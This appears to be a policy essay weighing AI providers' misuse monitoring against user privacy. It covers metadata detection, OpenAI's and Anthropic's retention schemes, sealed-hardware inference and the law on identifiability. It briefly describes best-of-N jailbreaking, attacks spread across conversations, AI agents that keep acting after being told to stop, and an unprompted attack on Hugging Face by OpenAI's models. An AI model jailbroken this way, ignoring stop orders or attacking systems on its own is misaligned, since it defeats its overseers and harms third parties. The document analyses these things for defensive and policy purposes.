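| Self-harm | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Metadata was not the sole top choice for any type of abuse, partly because three small sites never chose it. Among the ten large providers, it led for spam, bots and misinformation, each time by three votes to two. People often commit these kinds of abuse in bulk or through coordinated accounts, which leaves traces in metadata. The margin was only one vote, but the pattern fits WhatsApp's experience.

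Few services used metadata to find hate speech or posts about self-harm, which depend on what someone wrote. Eight of the nine used it to find child sexual abuse imagery, but nobody considered it the most useful technique for that. Several respondents described metadata as a first indication that prompts a moderator to look at the content, a step that isn't available to an operator who can't read it.

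Pfefferkorn concludes that end-to-end encryption hinders abuse detection less than governments usually assume, with child sexual abuse imagery as the main exception. The survey supports this only weakly. Most respondents came from organizations where the researchers had contacts, and the survey did not define "most useful", so some respondents may have been thinking of accuracy and others of cost. Even the most useful technique available may also miss most abuse.

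### Why user reports help AI providers less

All 13 services accepted reports from users, and respondents most often rated user reports the most useful technique for nine of the 12 types of abuse. But reports can be false alarms. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable, according to Pfefferkorn. People can also organize false reports to get someone banned. WhatsApp therefore trusts a report more when it concerns the first message from an unknown number, and checks for coordination when the reported person did not start the conversation.

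Users report content only when they object to it. People who receive spam usually don't want it, but a person who asks a chatbot for malware and gets it has no reason to complain. Pfefferkorn notes that some people who receive child sexual abuse imagery want it and would not report it, though it's unclear how far this explains the low rating of user reports for that material.

User reporting, the technique that messaging services value most, is much less useful to an AI provider. The victims of a cyberattack may report it, but they usually can't know which AI conversations contributed to it.

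### Misuse spread over many conversations

Before 2026, an AI provider could offer zero data retention and still run safety software on every exchange, as long as it discarded the text afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that this was not enough for their most capable models, because some misuse is visible only across many exchanges.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may reveal a planned attack.

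Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until the model complies. It also mentions espionage and data extortion campaigns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds attackers who coordinate across accounts and AI agents that keep acting after they are told to stop.

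Metadata could probably help with some of these. Best-of-N jailbreaking should appear as a burst of requests of similar length, although a company's software that fills in a template could produce the same pattern. Coordinated accounts may share a network or a means of payment, much like the registrations that WhatsApp checks.

Houze's example is different because only the topics of the two conversations make them suspicious. In the logs, they might look like two ordinary conversations from one account. Adding up weak signals from metadata would not help if neither conversation produced any.

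### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic first responded by storing the content. Since June 9, 2026, it has by default kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, which at the time were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform, including to organizations that previously had zero data retention.

According to Anthropic, automated systems review the stored conversations, and by default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when the software flags a conversation, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or the law requires it to keep the data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists reducing false positives among Anthropic's stated purposes. This is plausible, since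 a reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can often see that it is harmless.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had expected customers to dislike the rule but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

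### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that was meant to detect the same patterns without letting its staff see the content. As OpenAI describes it, Private Safety Processing works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
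2. Safety software checks each exchange individually, as it did before.
3. An automated system also examines related exchanges together and looks for patterns of misuse.
4. If it finds one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected misuse.
5. OpenAI decides from this signal whether to take action. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to share conversations with OpenAI to appeal or explain what it was doing.

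The scheme covers business and API customers that OpenAI approves, not consumer ChatGPT plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to test it. Even under zero data retention, if software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, because US law requires the company to report such material.

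OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It has since published the paper. By November, its API documentation covered zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, which requires customers to set up their own storage.

The same documentation shows that OpenAI can, with advance written notice, withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer's use of a model and apply one of two alternatives. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reads it unless the law requires that. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may store conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

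OpenAI can therefore still use human review as a last resort. If it reviews only customers it already has reason to suspect, a smaller share of the flags should be false alarms.

### Anthropic's alternative for businesses

In September, Anthropic announced a scheme similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the scheme with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

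Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the fall. Until then, some customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated for the release of Fable 5.2 in November, still describes this as temporary. Safety classifiers continue to check these customers' requests in real time, but Anthropic has said that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough. It has apparently accepted this gap for a while to keep customers with strict privacy obligations.

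The schemes differ mainly in who stores the text and when the AI company's staff may read it:

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | When the AI company's staff may read them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | If the customer shares them |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | If the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | If a classifier flags them |
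| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Through controlled access, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses to | Not required; the customer reviews flags |

OpenAI's exception for images applies to all three of its arrangements.

### Who handles the false alarms

OpenAI's announcement and API documentation give no recall or false-positive rate for Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's announcement gives none for its scheme. Customers therefore can't tell from these documents how many alerts to expect.

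Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer of the Anthropic scheme has to provide the staff to deal with its alerts. Anthropic's classifier system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, flagged 0.05% of real exchanges. At that rate, a bank whose employees and agents have 200,000 exchanges with the model each day would get 100 alerts a day. If one exchange in a million were harmful, the bank would find at most one real case per 500 alerts. The enterprise scheme looks for patterns over time, so it may raise far fewer alerts than this, or more.

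An advantage of sending alerts to the customer is that its security team can check whether the customer hired someone to simulate an attack. The logs and the request may not show whether such an attack is authorized. The team can also recognize an employee's stolen account better than Anthropic could.

The arrangement fails when the customer is the attacker. A criminal front company would receive the alert about its own crime and could ignore it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention any signal to Anthropic in such a case. OpenAI does receive a signal and can act on it, but it cannot tell an authorized test from an attack by category and severity alone. To clear its name, an innocent customer may have to hand over the conversations it wanted to keep private.

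### Private inference

Storing conversations safely does not protect them while the model is running. *Private inference* addresses this by running the model in a *trusted execution environment*, protected hardware in which only approved code can read the data. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how a customer can check this:

1. The provider publishes the source code of its system, along with digital fingerprints of the finished software.
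2. The hardware signs a certificate, called an *attestation*, that identifies the code it is running.
3. The customer's software compares the certificate with the published fingerprints.
4. If they match, it sends the prompt in encrypted form, and only the approved code inside the protected machine can decrypt it.

Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already offer private inference. OpenAI introduced its version in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of customers on November 25, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

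An attestation proves which code is running, but the code may still have security flaws. In early November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's protected environment. The attacker used a flaw in the company's software to reach a control function that NEAR AI had left without a password. A company that reviews NEAR AI's software had reported the missing password in August but overlooked the other steps of the attack.

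The Phala server that attackers breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the hardware's protection. Miller argues that the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

These smaller providers get little outside checking, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software they use. Venice's system had a flaw that would let an insider read the model's answers, and four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed it. These cases involve small companies, so they are little evidence about OpenAI's system, but they show that hardware protection is much harder to deliver than to promise.

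### Letting software read the text

WhatsApp cannot read messages on its servers, so it relies on metadata and user reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have software read the content, and restrict who can see the text and the results. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes data that a company's employees can't see from data that its systems can't see. To scan a conversation, the company's software has to decrypt and read it wherever it is stored. By early September, neither company had published the criteria its software applies or an independent audit of its design.

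Software monitoring is easier to justify for a chatbot than for a messaging service. The software reads prompts that the chatbot provider's systems must already process to answer them, whereas a messaging service can deliver messages without reading them.

Pfefferkorn recounts how Apple announced in August 2021 that it would scan photos for child sexual abuse imagery as users uploaded them to its cloud service. The company put the plan on hold within weeks, after privacy, security and human rights advocates protested. Two researchers who had built a similar system for encrypted services considered their own design dangerous.

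Part of the worry also applies to AI, because a company can change what its software looks for. It could change a system that detects cyberattacks so that it detects criticism of a government, and customers might not notice.

As a possible remedy, a provider using private inference could run its detector inside the protected machine and release only a category and a severity. The attestation would let customers verify that the provider had not changed the detector. They would still need to know what it looks for, but publishing it in full would let attackers practice against it. An outside auditor could examine the detector in confidence and publish only its fingerprint, though this would require much better auditing than Miller found.

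A provider that ran no detector inside the machine would be in roughly WhatsApp's position. It would have sizes, timing and account activity, but few useful reports from users. It might still notice stolen credentials or hundreds of near-identical requests, but it would probably miss the connection between Houze's two conversations.

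## What metadata reveals about people, and the privacy cost of monitoring it

Advocates of mass surveillance often present collecting metadata as less invasive, since nobody reads messages or listens to calls. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* calls this argument the "appeal to metadata" and considers it at least partly flawed, because machine learning can infer sensitive content from patterns and because people use the word "metadata" loosely. An AI provider that keeps only token counts and timestamps could make the same argument. The best-known test of the argument used telephone records.

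### What call records revealed

Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, collected call and text logs from volunteers through an Android app. According to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*, 823 adults took part over eight months, and their logs covered 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts. For each call or text, the app recorded both parties' numbers, the time, the direction, and the duration or length, but not the audio or wording.

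Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes two of the inferences. One volunteer called a cardiologist, a drugstore and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats, and so probably had a heart condition. Another often called a gun dealer that advertised AR semiautomatic rifles and the support line of a company that makes them, and probably owned an AR rifle. The researchers drew these inferences from a small selection of volunteers, so the examples show that such inferences are possible but not how often they are correct.

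Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) reported an interim result that among volunteers who had a partner, over 60% called the partner's number most and over 70% texted it most. Finding out whether somebody had a partner at all was much harder. The high figures therefore resemble those of a closed-world test, because they cover only people already known to have a partner.

The logs contained phone numbers instead of names, but this gave little protection. Simple automated matching identified about a third of the numbers, as Boing Boing (2016) reports. By adding manual searches, the researchers identified 82% of a sample. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) covers this result, which is a share of the phone numbers in the logs, not of the volunteers.

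Mayer and colleagues called their dataset "small and unrepresentative", and they checked some inferences only against Facebook profiles. But they used fairly basic machine learning, so a government or phone company could probably infer more.

Researchers also estimated that one US National Security Agency investigation could reach roughly 25,000 people from a single starting number. The agency could examine the call records of everyone within two calls of a suspect, meaning the people the suspect had called and the people those contacts had called. An AI provider that follows shared networks or payment details from one suspicious account to others could also end up examining many innocent customers.

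The comparison with AI services is limited because phone records reveal so much mainly through whom people call, and a chatbot user always contacts the same company. Token counts and times reveal something about a person's habits, and Whisper Leak showed that packet sizes can reveal a topic, but neither is as plain as a call to a cardiologist. The list of websites that a research agent visits, however, is very similar to a list of phone numbers, and Jeong and colleagues recovered much of users' prompts from such lists.

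### Why more signals make people easier to identify

A provider with too many false alarms needs to collect a new signal or keep a longer history, and either one also helps tell innocent users apart.

Strong evidence of harmful use has to be rare among innocent people, and any rare trait helps to identify the people who have it. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of them harmful. To catch all 100 and have half of its flags correct, the provider needs a combination of signals that only 100 of the 999,900 innocent accounts share. A record that shows this combination, even without a name, must belong to one of 200 accounts. Two unrelated facts that are each true of one user in 15, perhaps a time zone and a type of software, would on average narrow the 200 to about one.

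Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, measured this effect on the phone records of 43,606 people. They imagined an attacker who has a week of records about a known person and wants to find the same person in an older dataset without names. Their neural network converted each person's week of calls and texts into a list of numbers, called a profile. During training, it minimized

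max(0, *d*(same person) − *d*(different person) + *λ*)

where *d* is the distance between two profiles and *λ* is a safety margin. The result is zero only when two profiles of one person, from different weeks, are closer together than profiles of two different people by at least *λ*. To identify someone, the attacker looks for the nearest profile in the older data.

| Records the attacker has | Right person ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
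| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| Those of the person's contacts as well | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% |

A random guess would be right about 0.002% of the time. Including the contacts of contacts raised the first figure only to 56.7%. With records 20 weeks apart, the attack still identified 24% of people, so a company cannot solve the problem by giving everyone a new pseudonym every few months. However, the attacker knew that the target was in the dataset. Without that knowledge, the nearest profile would often belong to someone else.

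Other kinds of metadata are at least as distinctive. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. Four purchases with a known place and time were enough to single out 90% of them, and also knowing the prices raised the risk of identification by 22% on average. Making the data coarser gave little anonymity.

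None of these datasets came from an AI service, and a provider usually knows who its customers are anyway. Identifiability matters most when the logs leave the company, for example through a leak, a court order or a research project. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping a running score for each account and deleting the signals used to compute it, but it then has less evidence for reviewing the score if a customer disputes it.

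### Metadata under European law

US law protects the content of communications much more than their metadata. As Mayer and colleagues explain, a police officer can get calling records with a subpoena, which is little more than a formal letter. European law draws a weaker distinction.

The 2002 ePrivacy Directive covers communications networks and services, and its Article 5 protects the confidentiality of messages and their "traffic data." Anyone other than the users needs the users' consent or legal authorization to intercept or store either. Article 6 requires carriers to erase or anonymize traffic data once they no longer need it to transmit the message, with exceptions such as billing. An internet provider that analyzed packet sizes to find harmful AI conversations would therefore need the users' consent or a specific law authorizing it.

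In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice rejected laws that made carriers keep everyone's traffic and location data. It held that such data can produce a profile "no less sensitive" than the content of the messages. But it also distinguished the two, reasoning that keeping metadata leaves the essence of the right to privacy intact because it does not reveal the content.

An AI company is one end of the exchange, not just its carrier, so its own logs fall mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, considering cost, time and technology. A combination of details can also identify someone. *Semantic alignment of the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive metadata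 model* gives the example of a 24-year-old man with breast cancer who belongs to a minority group, whom almost anyone could find without knowing his name.

Token counts stored under a customer's account number are personal data. Removing the account number may not change that. Creţu and colleagues argue that interaction records remain personal data even when their pseudonyms change, because an attacker can link records from the same person.

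The GDPR allows monitoring if the company has a legal basis, which can be its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and limits how much data the company can collect and how long it can keep them. Article 22 also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, which could include closing an account someone depends on for work. In some cases where the law allows such decisions, the person can demand human intervention. A human reviewing a content-blind detector's decision would have only the same metadata to look at.

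### Padding and outside overseers

Padding blinds a hospital's security team as thoroughly as a secret police force, while the AI provider can still count every token.

If the hospital pays for its employees' accounts, the provider can instead send it token counts and times directly, over a channel that a stranger cannot read. The case for leaving traffic unpadded is therefore weak. Padding would shut out only observers the provider will not or need not cooperate with, including eavesdroppers. But outside oversight would then depend on the provider's honesty, which is a problem for a regulator that wants to check on the provider itself.

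Under private inference, the provider's staff are in a similar position to the hospital. If the approved code pads the model's answers before they leave the protected hardware, the staff can't get exact token counts unless that code also releases them.

### Who bears the false alarms

Each day, the detector in the earlier example catches 90 harmful conversations and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The harm from those false alarms depends on what the provider does with a flag.

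If employees review every flag, they read about 10,000 harmless private conversations a day. At two minutes each, this would take 42 people working full time. If the provider instead suspends every flagged account, and each flag comes from a different account, it makes 111 wrongful suspensions for each justified one.

Reporting users to the authorities requires far more certainty than suspending them, because an unjustified suspension can be reversed in a day and a police investigation is much harder to undo. If reviewers confirmed all 90 real cases and cleared 99% of the false alarms, they would still pass on about 100 innocent conversations, so more than half of the reports would be wrong. Reviewers can clear false alarms this well only by reading the conversations. With metadata alone, they could not clear most of the 10,000.

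At a 1% false-positive rate, if errors were independent, someone who has one harmless conversation a day would have a 97% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice errors cluster, so a smaller number of people with unusual habits would be flagged repeatedly.

Monitoring also affects people whom no detector flags. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, points out that a person who does not feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. This harm would be hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record. It also depends on what users believe about the monitoring, so a promise to collect only metadata would help only if they trusted it.

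### Monitoring models instead of users

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, would stop monitoring users altogether and monitor AI models instead. He made this argument in *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2026 and published the next month. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes it. Marlinspike said current practice is to score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He called the result larger and more efficient than any earlier system of mass surveillance.

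Marlinspike's alternative is for AI companies to train narrow models that each recognize one kind of bad behavior, and use them to check the general models for bad tendencies. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, asked whether AI watching AI really counts, and mentioned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Marlinspike said it does.

That attack supports his side, because no user had ordered it and monitoring users would have been irrelevant. A company can also look for such tendencies in its own tests without violating any customer's privacy.

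The proposal does much less about people who misuse a model that works as intended. A model that finds security flaws shows no bad tendency, whether it does so for an authorized tester or a thief. The company could refuse such work to everyone, but then defenders would lose it too. Monitoring models is also harder to separate from monitoring users in a live service than in a laboratory, because Marlinspike's narrow models would have to process customers' conversations to check the general models during use.

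AI companies argue that some misuse is too dangerous to ignore, including attacks visible only across many exchanges. The strongest point in their favor is that the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon never agreed to the attacker's privacy terms. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike launches a privacy first alternative to ChatGPT* describes a philosophical disagreement in which Marlinspike accepts, to avoid surveillance, limits on what a company can do, while OpenAI wants visibility to manage risk.

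This argument justifies looking for rare, severe harms, but it does not justify doing so with content-blind monitoring, which has low precision when harm is rare. It also does not justify using the same system for minor rule violations, where the harm prevented may be smaller than the harm to innocent users.

### How far sealed hardware can help

Marlinspike promises that only the user can read a conversation with his chatbot, Confer. The chatbot still has to run a large model on a server, and *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) reports that it does so in a trusted execution environment, with open-source software that users can verify. Confer therefore depends on trusted execution environments, whose limits worry other privacy advocates.

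*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains that end-to-end encryption mathematically guarantees that a messaging company cannot access messages. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about AI features that run entirely on the user's phone than about those that need so much computing power that they have to run on a company's server. Companies offer trusted execution environments (TEEs) as the solution for features that run on their servers.

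The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, warns that this protection fails against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the machine. The attacker could be an insider at the company that runs the machine, which is the party the hardware is supposed to keep out. De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues argue in *AI Assistants* that protected hardware is better than processing readable text on an ordinary server but cannot replace end-to-end encryption.

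*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports several flaws that broke the privacy model of WhatsApp's system for AI features such as message summaries. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has fixed them. The audit took place before launch, so it is evidence that careful outside review can work, at least for a company that can afford it.

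*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the objections seriously but calls the reasons for using protected hardware compelling. MIRI is interested in monitoring AI development, possibly under an international treaty whose parties would not trust each other with raw data. The objections also apply differently to a detector than to a messenger. Protected hardware gives less privacy to someone who would otherwise send messages over Signal, but more to a chatbot user whose provider would otherwise store everything.

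Meta has tried combining private conversations with automated moderation on a large scale. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) analyzes Incognito Chat, a text-only mode of Meta's AI assistant announced in May 2026. Automated moderation runs inside a protected environment, which is designed so that nobody at Meta, including administrators, can read a conversation to check the moderation. The paper adds a legal consequence, "no knowledge, no liability", which would give companies a reason other than users' privacy to seal their services. Barczentewicz acknowledges that human review becomes harder and defends the trade-off.

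### What each option exposes

The options differ in what someone would learn from the stored data, whether that person is a thief, an employee or a court:

| What the provider stores | What it exposes | Can it clear an innocent user? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full conversations | Everything the user and the model wrote | Usually |
| Metadata | Habits, often identity, sometimes topics; for agents, the sites they visited | Rarely |
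| Activations | Potentially much of the meaning, to someone who has the model | Perhaps, with further analysis |
| A sealed classifier's verdict | The category and severity of suspected misuse | Only if the user shares the conversation |

Metadata reveals less than the full text of the same conversations, but a provider that stores it usually does so for every user and for a long time, because weak signals are useful only in quantity. A sealed classifier can examine all the text and release nothing about the conversations it does not flag. In the example, that would leave about 10,000 records a day instead of a million. If the hardware works, the classifier can therefore expose less about users than a system that stores only metadata.

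Storing activations is a poor compromise, because they take up far more space than the text and may reveal much of it. A probe that reads them during the exchange and keeps only a score is closer to the sealed classifier.

Unlike a year of token counts, a verdict such as "suspected cyberattack, high severity" is an accusation, and it could be more damaging to an innocent customer than the conversation itself. Deleting flags that lead to no action would limit the damage, but the provider would lose part of the history it needs to combine weak evidence against an account.
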